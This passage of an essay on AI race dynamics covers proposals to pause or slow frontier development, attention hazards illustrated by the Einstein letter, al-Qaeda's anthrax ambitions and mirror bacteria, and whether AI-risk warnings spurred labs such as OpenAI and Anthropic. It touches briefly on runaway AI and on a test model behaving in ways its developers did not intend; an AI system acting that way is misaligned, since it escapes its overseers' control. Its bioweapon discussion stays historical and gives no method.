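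China would surely not stop just because the United States asked it to, but Bessent's remark leaves open whether it would stop under an agreement that both countries could check. Each government can also cite the other's refusal as proof that it must continue. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back.

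The size of the lead also matters. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are a few months apart and that American models are usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the Ukrainian news site Fraza. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. China's progress is therefore a weak reason to reject a six-week delay, though it may be a reason to reject a three-year one. It is also a weak reason for American companies to race one another.

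Faster American development may also speed up Chinese development. Chinese companies can learn from published American research, train their models on the output of American ones, or steal the models themselves. Amodei wants stronger security and tighter chip export controls, which would lengthen the American lead without any need to build faster. Supporters of a pause can endorse these measures, since a longer lead allows a longer pause. But the measures may also make China more hostile, and in the race model, if the runner-up's hostility doubles along with the lead, the leader can be no more careful than before.

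The US and Chinese governments cooperate a little. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and further talks about advanced AI. Neither the channel nor the talks commit anyone to slow down, but a reliable way to report accidents would be useful to any later agreement and might prevent one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack.

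### Slowing down together

If competition stops each developer from being careful, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down at once. Employees of the leading laboratories called for this in 2026 in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

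In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Studying those models to solve alignment would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He now believes researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's view that a late pause is worth more than an early one.

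He proposed that developers let in independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter for the other two steps because a company is more likely to slow down if it can check that its rivals have done so too. Companies also need governments' help, because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product.

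His November essay proposed legislation based on some of this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists compulsory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, permanent outside evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance. It also describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This is at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic is trying voluntarily, which fits Amodei's argument that rules for everyone can be stricter than one company's promises.

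Elon Musk, the head of xAI, also endorsed a slower pace, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would not prevent accidents inside a laboratory, such as the Hugging Face breach. A company could also still use its unreleased models to build stronger ones.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race encourages dangerous behaviour but objects to letting Amodei set its speed. Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown might protect its position. This is a good reason to have a public authority set the limits, but it doesn't justify rejecting limits altogether, because a company that would gain from a slowdown may still be right that the race is moving too fast.

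Others want a complete stop. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, members of the US Congress, have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. In November Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks once preferred narrow technical rules, but decided a blunter measure was necessary after companies blocked them for years. The pause would exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to existing models while making them more secure.

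Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that people can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns rivals, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The same question applies to anyone who argues that rivals would build AI anyway. If they would still build it after everyone else had agreed to stop, they have another reason for building it and should defend that reason instead.

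On the same panel as Hendrycks, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". At present this is an exaggeration, because the largest training runs need huge data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor without watching ordinary people's computers. But training methods are becoming more efficient. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones after reportedly using far less computing power. If such gains continue, inspecting large data centres will uncover fewer dangerous projects, and governments will have to either monitor much smaller computers or let the ban weaken.

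Hodak's objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause of a year or two. Hendrycks's indefinite pause falls between the two, and how much surveillance it would need depends on how soon researchers could make it safe to end the pause.

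## Judging whether a warning will spread the danger it describes

Campaigners for a pause have to tell governments how powerful advanced AI could become. A minister who hears this may decide to ban it, or that her own country must have it first. The researcher who saw troubling test results at her company has the same difficulty. If she announces that the new model can break into almost any computer network, she gives regulators a reason to act and criminals a reason to steal the model. Before she speaks, she needs some idea of how many people her warning would restrain and how many it would encourage.

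### Attention hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can do harm. Publishing the genetic sequence of a lethal virus creates a data hazard, because somebody could use it to make the virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such details. For example, a physicist who learns that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb can work out much of the rest. Drawing attention to a dangerous possibility creates an attention hazard, even if the possibility is already public.

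Repeating information that is already public can still do harm, because someone who wants to hurt people has many methods to choose from and has to find a good one. Suppose a terrorist group has 100 ideas for a weapon, only one of which would work, and needs a year to test each. On average it will take about 50 years to find the right one. If officials announce that five of the ideas frighten them most, and the right one is among the five, the group needs only about three years, even though the officials have published no instructions. Bostrom points out that the better defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

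An editor can often deal with a data hazard by cutting the instructions from a paper and keeping the conclusion. With an attention hazard, the conclusion is itself dangerous, and a clumsy attempt to hide it may draw more attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A more serious failure began in 1940, when American researchers stopped publishing their work on fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, to keep it from Germany. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had vanished from foreign journals, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

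A warning can lead someone to build the thing it describes by showing that it is possible, that it is powerful, or that rivals want it. Proof that it is possible matters most to people who doubt it. Before August 1945, a government might have feared wasting a fortune on an atomic bomb that could never work, but after Hiroshima every government knew that one could. Power attracts people who want an advantage, so a warning that a few pounds of germs could kill half a city could attract anyone who wants to do that. Even a peaceful government that would never build a bomb for its own sake may build one if it learns that its enemy wants one and thinks the enemy is about to build it.

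### Weighing extra projects against safer ones

The formula for the unilateralist's curse also gives the chance that at least one of several independent projects causes a catastrophe. For five projects with a 4% risk each, it is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18.5%. A warning could make developers more careful but also prompt two more groups to start.

| What happens | Projects | Risk of each | Total risk |
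|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody warns | 5 | 4% | 18.5% |
| Developers become much more careful | 7 | 2.5% | 16.2% |
| Developers become somewhat more careful | 7 | 3% | 19.2% |
| The first five become much more careful, but the newcomers are reckless | 5 and 2 | 2.5% and 6% | 22.1% |
| Three developers stop and nobody new starts | 2 | 4% | 7.8% |

With seven projects, the warning lowers the total risk only if it cuts the risk of each project below about 2.9%. When the risks are small, the total is roughly the number of projects times the risk of each, so a warning that doubles the number of projects has to halve the risk of each to keep the total the same. The fourth row may be the most realistic of those with newcomers, because people who hear of a terrible danger and decide to build it anyway are unlikely to be careful.

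These totals assume that the projects fail independently, but AI companies' failures would probably be linked. In the extreme case, every project has the same hidden flaw, so all of them fail or none does. The total risk is then 4% whether there are five projects or seven, so any warning that makes developers more careful helps. Extra projects can also do more harm than the table suggests if they make the others hurry.

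The projects a warning has inspired are hard to count, because some of their founders would have started anyway and others keep their work secret. Three well-documented warnings show what to look for.

### The Einstein-Szilard letter

In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard and two fellow Hungarians, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, wanted to keep uranium from the Belgian Congo out of German hands. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein’s Fateful Letter* (2020), they went to Albert Einstein partly because he knew the Queen of Belgium. Their plan grew into a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August. He warned that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, although he thought they might be too heavy for aircraft to carry. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and he advised the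 president to secure a supply of ore and speed up research. Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up an advisory Uranium Committee.

Germany never came close to building the bomb the letter warned of, but the letter helped start the programme that built the first atomic bombs. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

Historians disagree about how much the letter helped. The Nuclear Museum is certain that it was vital, since it led directly to the Uranium Committee. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks that the United States might well have built the bomb at about the same time without the letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and the committee achieved little. By early 1941 it had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon.

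The decisive push came from Britain. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium, light enough for an aircraft to carry easily. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025) credits their paper with starting the British programme. The government's MAUD Committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans believed, and sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to tell them so. After he reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, Bush and his colleagues took the work away from the Uranium Committee and expanded it. By late 1942 the full Manhattan Project was under way.

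Wellerstein has the better case, because the American programme had been drifting for well over a year when the British report arrived. He attributes the letter's fame to the US government, which in 1945 slipped it into many early copies of its official history of the bomb. The support of a famous pacifist helped to justify what the government had done.

This reduces the influence of Einstein's letter, but not of warnings in general. Frisch and Peierls also feared a German bomb, and they argued that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with the same weapon. Unlike Einstein, they supported their warning with a calculation. His letter mainly drew attention to a possibility that physicists had been discussing openly for months, and it led to a committee. The Americans built a factory because the British gave them good evidence that the bomb would work.

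Silence would probably not have kept the bomb unknown for long. After the war the physicist Ernest Lawrence said that one of his American colleagues had been about to discover fission. He thought the Americans would have discovered it within a few weeks if the Germans had not published first. And no one in 1939 could have known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Richard Feynman, who worked on the American one, still thought years later that he had been right to join for that reason. But Bostrom recounts that Feynman blamed himself for not reconsidering once it was clear that Germany could be beaten without the bomb. Szilard did reconsider, and in 1945 he drafted a petition to limit the use of the weapon he had helped to start, but by then the army controlled it and he could no longer take back his warning.

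### Zawahiri's memo on biological weapons

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul that the seller claimed had come from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. They contained a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, dated 15 April 1999. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of it. Zawahiri had been reading about chemical and biological weapons and wrote that his group had noticed them only because "the enemy drew our attention to them", with frequent warnings that people could make such weapons from materials that were easy to get.

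Zawahiri was a surgeon and had surely heard of anthrax, but the warnings seem to have made it look more promising to him as a weapon for a group like his. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. One of those warnings may have come from William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 he held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. A photograph of Cohen with the bag reportedly turned up in Afghanistan.

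Other evidence makes the warnings look less important. George Tenet, who led the CIA at the time, thought al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2026) describes acquiring weapons of mass destruction, which Osama bin Laden called a religious duty, as a longstanding ambition of the group's leaders. Both accounts are compatible with the memo, since al-Qaeda may have wanted such a weapon all along and American officials may have helped it choose which kind. Zawahiri was also trying to interest a colleague in the idea, and the enemy's fear was a persuasive argument for it.

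The programme began the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, the Pakistani microbiologist Abdur Rauf Ahmed, could not obtain a lethal strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree and had to abandon his laboratory in Kandahar when the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001. The Belfer Center takes the project more seriously, because Zawahiri ran it personally and probably meant it to kill as many people as a nuclear bomb. That is good evidence of his intent, but he was far from being able to carry it out. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money, sprayed Tokyo in 1993 with a harmless anthrax strain used to make vaccines.

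Zawahiri was impressed by the claim that such weapons are easy to make, which was the least accurate part of the warnings. An attacker has to obtain a lethal strain, grow it in quantity, refine the spores and spread them effectively, and even governments have struggled with some of these steps. An official who exaggerates how easy a weapon is to make may win more money for defence, but he also makes the weapon look more attractive. The exaggeration may have done some accidental good by tempting al-Qaeda into a project beyond its abilities, but an official could hardly plan on that.

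### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

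In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror life, which they thought might become possible in 10 to 30 years. The 38 scientists included two Nobel laureates and several people who had once hoped to create it themselves. Until then, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, worried scientists had mostly discussed the danger in small private meetings.

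They had considered whether publicity would help someone build the organism. The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, which they released with the article, explains why they went ahead. Building it within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists and a large budget. A terrorist group could not manage that alone, but it might one day build the organism if well-meaning scientists had already done the hard parts. A public warning would make those scientists stop and would tell the terrorists very little that they could use soon. In the earlier table's terms, the newcomers would have almost no chance of success and the serious projects would close.

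So far, events have mostly gone as they hoped. In 2025 two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not be severely dangerous. In October the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could lead to firmer action by governments.

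Public bodies took up the risk of mirror organisms in 2026. In March, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a warning and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. The American policy of July that bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research also covers mirror organisms, according to a footnote in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026). Scientists met again in Singapore in September to work on recommendations.

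There is no binding worldwide ban on creating mirror bacteria, and scientists disagree about how early research should stop, because the techniques that might lead to a mirror bacterium also produce useful drugs, such as etelcalcetide, which already treats dialysis patients. Meanwhile, the technical work is getting easier. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes a synthetic cell that researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled in 2026 from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was neither a mirror cell nor truly alive, but building a living mirror cell would require the same skills. In January Amodei warned that a sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to build one.

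The claim that all the research has stopped is based on what the scientists know, and anyone working on the idea in secret would not tell them. Several of them also changed their minds because of their own analysis, before the public heard anything, so those decisions should be credited to private discussion. Publication reached people who had not been at the meetings, including funders who might otherwise have paid for the work. The scientists also gave up little by stopping, because nobody was close to success and mirror bacteria promised few benefits that mirror molecules could not provide on their own.

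### Why the warnings had different effects

| | Atomic bomb, 1939 | Biological weapons, 1990s | Mirror bacteria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the hearers build it? | Yes, at great expense | Al-Qaeda tried and failed | Not for at least a decade, and only with much help |
| Could they prevent it? | Not in Germany | Governments could make it harder | Yes, by refusing to do or fund the work |
| Were any of them rivals? | The United States and Germany | Al-Qaeda and the United States | Mostly colleagues |
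| Was the idea already known? | Yes, to physicists | Yes, for decades | Yes, to specialists |

The idea was already known in all three cases, so that cannot explain why they turned out differently. Saying that a warning contains nothing new is therefore a weak defense of it. Such a warning poses little data hazard, but most of the danger may come from the attention it draws to the idea.

Whether the hearers could prevent the danger mattered much more. A biologist who learned about mirror bacteria could help by doing nothing, and a funder could help by rejecting a proposal. Roosevelt could not close a laboratory in Berlin, so building a bomb seemed to be his only protection. If there had been a reliable way to inspect German laboratories, the same letter might have led to inspections instead of the Uranium Committee.

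Rivalry made the difference larger. An atomic bomb protects its owner, or at least frightens the owner's enemies, and it can destroy their cities without harming the owner's. A mirror bacterium would probably infect the people who released it, so it is nearly useless to a government. Someone who wants to kill indiscriminately could still use it, so the technical barrier matters more than the general agreement among scientists. If someone developed an effective vaccine, a government could protect its own citizens, and the same warning might start to interest armies in mirror bacteria as a weapon.

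A warning can be more dangerous or more useful when its audience is able to build what it describes. Al-Qaeda's incompetence limited the harm done by officials like Cohen. If the audience can build the thing, the effect depends on what they want. The biologists best placed to create mirror life were also the people whose restraint did the most good. Three cases cannot prove a general rule, and historians remember warnings that had dramatic results better than those that had none. Still, warnings look safest when the audience can stop the danger by their own restraint and would gain little by building first, and most dangerous when the audience can build, cannot stop anyone else, and fear being second.

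A warning can spread danger even when it is kept private. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, and Frisch and Peierls wrote for a few officials. Their warnings led to secret weapons programmes that the public could not debate. If the scientists who warned about mirror life had warned only defence ministries, a general might have asked whether an enemy was already working on it.

### The cost of silence

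Deciding not to warn is also a risk. Bostrom writes that the dangers of ignorance are often greater than those of knowledge, and that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist. In his paper he catalogues possible harms but does not try to measure how often they outweigh the benefits.

Silence does not make the existing projects safer. If the biologists had kept quiet, governments and charities might have spent years paying well-meaning researchers to solve the hardest problems in making mirror life. By the time somebody noticed the danger, a small group might have been able to finish the work. Officials cannot restrict funding for work on an organism they have never heard of, and doctors cannot prepare for an infection that nobody will describe to them. Voters also need to know about a danger before they can consent to the risk or to paying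 for protection.

Staying silent may also fail to stop new projects from starting. In the earlier example, a warning inspired two new projects and cut the risk of all seven to 3% each, which raised the total risk from 18.5% to 19.2%. But the two extra groups might have heard about the technology anyway, perhaps from a company's advertising. If they start without a warning, there are seven projects with a risk of 4% each, and the total is 24.9%. The warning is therefore better than silence if the chance of their starting anyway is above about 12%. This condition is easy to meet for a technology that companies are already promoting.

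Secrecy also benefits the people who keep the secret. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes, argued that officials with access to classified information gain status and power from it, so they tend to see publication as a threat. A company can also claim that publication is dangerous in order to hide an embarrassing safety test. People outside the organisation should therefore help to judge whether a secret is worth keeping. A warning can also be published when it should have been kept secret, because of the unilateralist's curse. If many people know about a danger, the one who most overrates publicity is likely to publish first. A person with a warning should consult others who understand it, including some with no stake in the project.

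Most warnings can also be given without publishing everything. The researcher at the AI company could give the detailed test results to a regulator and to independent evaluators who can check them. She could tell the public that the model had behaved in ways its developers did not intend, and ask for a particular safeguard, such as an outside test before release. She does not need to explain how to reproduce the behaviour. She should not claim that the model would give its owner a decisive advantage, or that a foreign rival is about to build one, unless she has good evidence and the audience needs to know. Such claims might get her more attention, but some of it would come from people who want the model for themselves.

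## Finding out whether warnings about AI produced more AI projects

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky had spent much of his career warning that AGI could kill everyone. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in the subject, with helping DeepMind raise money when few investors took AGI seriously, and with influencing the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

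If Altman was right, the warnings were a large-scale attention hazard, because they drew people into building the technology they were warned about. But Altman had reasons to say this whether or not it was true, since it made Yudkowsky, one of his fiercest critics, look like an unwilling ally. What the founders wrote and did at the time is better evidence.

### DeepMind's early backers

Yudkowsky's research institute, then called the Singularity Institute, ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with support from the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. According to *Ego, Fear and Money*, a 2023 New York Times history, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested. He had become worried about AI after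 reading Yudkowsky's essays.

Elon Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis himself warned him about AI. According to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk said at a 2012 meeting that a colony on Mars could preserve humanity if disaster struck the Earth, and Hassabis answered that a dangerous AI might follow people there. Musk then put about $5 million into DeepMind to monitor it.

None of these people gave DeepMind's founders the idea of AGI. Hassabis had wanted to build it since he was young, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, though in 2011 he also called AI his number one risk for the century. The people worried about AI supplied money and introductions when most investors would not fund a company with no product and a goal that sounded like science fiction. By the time Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its program for learning Atari games had impressed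 the industry, and the company no longer needed their help. So Altman's claim about DeepMind is roughly right, but it applies only to the first few years.

### The emails behind OpenAI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Musk recommended it within weeks and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for AI safety research, so at first the warnings led to safety work and no new laboratory. In February Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he too recommended Bostrom's book.

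Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made public the messages he and Altman exchanged next. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk in May 2015 that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he wrote that the aim would be to create the first general AI and that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it.

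Bostrom's book does not tell readers to start a company. Altman got from the danger to the company by adding two premises, that nobody could prevent AI and that the outcome depended on who built it first. He gave Musk no argument for the first premise, and Musk did not ask for one. Had either man thought that governments could restrain Google, the same fear might have led them to lobby for laws. (Altman did promise to support regulation, but he planned to release a letter calling for it only after the laboratory was under way.)

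Musk testified in 2026 that he had asked Larry Page, a founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). He said Page thought this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for minding. Musk said OpenAI existed because of that remark. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026) reports that he also said he would have started a nonprofit for safe AI "with or without" Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman.

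When Musk gave this testimony, he was asking for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust, and his case depended on OpenAI having had a charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said that Musk had wanted to run a for-profit OpenAI himself. *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) summed up hours of Savitt's questions as implying that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. Musk also acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit. The court never decided who was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

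The emails of 2015 and 2016 are more reliable, since the two men were writing privately and were still friends. They show real fear, although much of it concerned who would control AI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be terrible because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The following year OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, raised the same danger in an email to Musk and Altman, writing "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we", as quoted in The Tech Emails Files.

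Competition began on the day OpenAI launched. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to his researchers, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Two months later Musk called for "a high sense of urgency" and wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. In a race to build something dangerous, overestimating competitors makes every team hurry to beat rivals that are weaker than it believes, though it may be good advice for a business.

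### Laboratories founded out of distrust

In late 2020 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Amodei has said the group believed that AI models would keep improving if developers trained them with more computing power, and that this alone would not make them safe. He has denied that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and says it is more productive to pursue your own vision with people you trust than to argue with someone else's. Tallinn led the first large investment in Anthropic, of $124 million, but has since said he isn't sure that Anthropic or anyone else should be building such systems.

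Anthropic presented the race differently to investors. In 2023 TechCrunch obtained one of its fundraising documents, in which the company predicted that those with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. That prediction gives investors a reason to invest immediately, while a warning that AI is dangerous may make them hesitate.

Musk's second AI company followed the same pattern faster. He registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. When he introduced xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. Nicolas Kayser-Bril complains in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that none of the executives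 who signed the letter kept to it. xAI could have said in its defence that its first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4, but adding a competitor was unlikely to slow AI development.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later. The company promised to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, and it raised a billion dollars within three months. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI and another signatory of the pause letter, founded a nonprofit called LawZero. It aims to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own and could therefore help check more dangerous systems.

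Each of these founders, except LawZero's, believed that AI was dangerous and that the people leading its development at the time could not be trusted with it. Musk and Altman distrusted Google, Amodei's group wanted to get away from OpenAI's leadership, and Musk later came to distrust OpenAI too. If people conclude from a warning that safety depends on who builds AI, any falling-out among the builders can lead to another lab.

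### Counting the projects

Famous founders are a small and unrepresentative sample. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has twice tried to count every active AGI project in the world. Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) listed 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72.

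Almost all of the apparent 60% growth in the number of projects after the warnings of 2014 and 2015 came from a better search. The later count used a database of companies, a website where programmers share code, and tips from people who had read the first survey. When Fitzgerald and colleagues used what they had learned to correct the earlier figure, they found that 70 projects had been active in 2017. Thirteen of those had stopped by 2020 and 15 new ones had started, so the real increase was two.

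Even the corrected figures cannot show what effect the warnings had, because nobody made a similar count before *Superintelligence* was published. The figures also count a tiny university group the same as DeepMind, though the largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Most of the 72 projects did no work on safety, and some openly dismissed the danger. This suggests that fear of AI did not inspire most of them, although a warning can also lead people to want the power it describes and ignore the danger.

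Newer lists use different criteria. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, lists companies that have said they intend to build AGI, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whereas GCRI looked for research projects of any size, including academic ones. Comparing the two totals would therefore measure the difference in criteria.

### What would have happened without the warnings

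Google set up its deep learning team, Google Brain, in 2011. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has always thought the fear that AI will cause human extinction foolish. Both came before *Superintelligence*, during or soon after a run of successes in deep learning. This method of training large artificial neural networks started to beat its rivals at recognising speech and images once researchers had fast enough chips. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek both began in 2023, and neither presented itself as a response to the danger. Cheap computing, a method that worked and the prospect of profit were evidently enough to produce capable laboratories.

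Money has since become an even better explanation for new AI projects. PitchBook's *Emerging Space Brief AGI Research* (2024) credits ChatGPT with driving more investment in the field, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. Investors who have watched a chatbot attract hundreds of millions of users can see that AI is powerful without Yudkowsky's warnings.

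| Laboratory | Part the warnings played | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Worried backers supplied some of the first money | Its founders already wanted to build AGI |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Fear of AI in Google's hands was the main stated reason | Deep learning was succeeding, and Musk wanted control |
| Anthropic, 2021 | The founders and their first lead investor feared AI | Larger models kept getting better |
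| xAI, 2023 | Musk said he would have preferred a pause | ChatGPT's success and his feud with OpenAI |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Safety was its stated purpose | Investors were eager to fund famous researchers |

The case that warnings about AI led to a new project is strongest for OpenAI. Its founders gave up easier ways to make money, wrote privately about the danger, and cited that danger when recruiting people. Without the warnings, OpenAI probably wouldn't have been founded in 2015, and so neither would Anthropic in 2021, though other companies might well have taken their places. The warnings did much less to create xAI, whose founder held a grudge and had a commercial model to copy.

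#### Speed

A warning can also change how fast developers work without changing how many there are. OpenAI bet early on very large language models, and its release of ChatGPT started the commercial race. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting such a race. According to *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel (The Atlantic, 2023), OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and hurried to release ChatGPT in November 2022. If so, Anthropic's existence helped speed up the race even though it had held back its product.

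OpenAI meanwhile wanted fewer competitors. Willison (2026) reproduces an October 2022 email from the trial, in which Altman told his board that OpenAI should release a small free model soon. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". This may have been caution about the spread of AI or ordinary business strategy. Two months later, ChatGPT's success was bringing far more money to new efforts than a free model could have kept away.

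#### Caution

The warnings also made some developers more careful. Altman's November 2015 plan would have required the board's consent before anyone released technology that could compromise humanity's safety. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent told Musk that giving away AI research might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to powerful AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all set up safety teams early.

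If the warnings brought dangerous AI forward, the extra care they prompted in developers has to make up for the lost years of research. Suppose that research lowers the risk from AI by 10% a year. The extra care then has to cut the risk by 19% if the warnings brought dangerous AI forward by two years, and by about 41% if they brought it forward by five. But researchers could learn little about superintelligence from the weak models of 2015. If early research lowered the risk by only 2% a year, making up for five lost years would require a cut of less than 10%, which is much more plausible.

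Defenders of the worried founders add that without them, the heads of the leading AI companies would be telling the public there was nothing to fear, as the heads of most dangerous industries do. When a chief executive admits that his product might kill everyone, politicians can regulate it more easily. This benefit is smaller if other leaders would have become frightened anyway once they saw what the systems could do, as Geoffrey Hinton did. Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, had known the arguments for years but left Google to speak about the danger only in 2023, after recent models had convinced him that AGI was much closer than he had thought.

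The warnings probably changed who led the field more than they changed the number of laboratories. They probably also brought the race forward, by an amount nobody can measure, and they led to more safety work. Whether the result was good depends on how much the years lost to the earlier race were worth.

### Warnings and national projects

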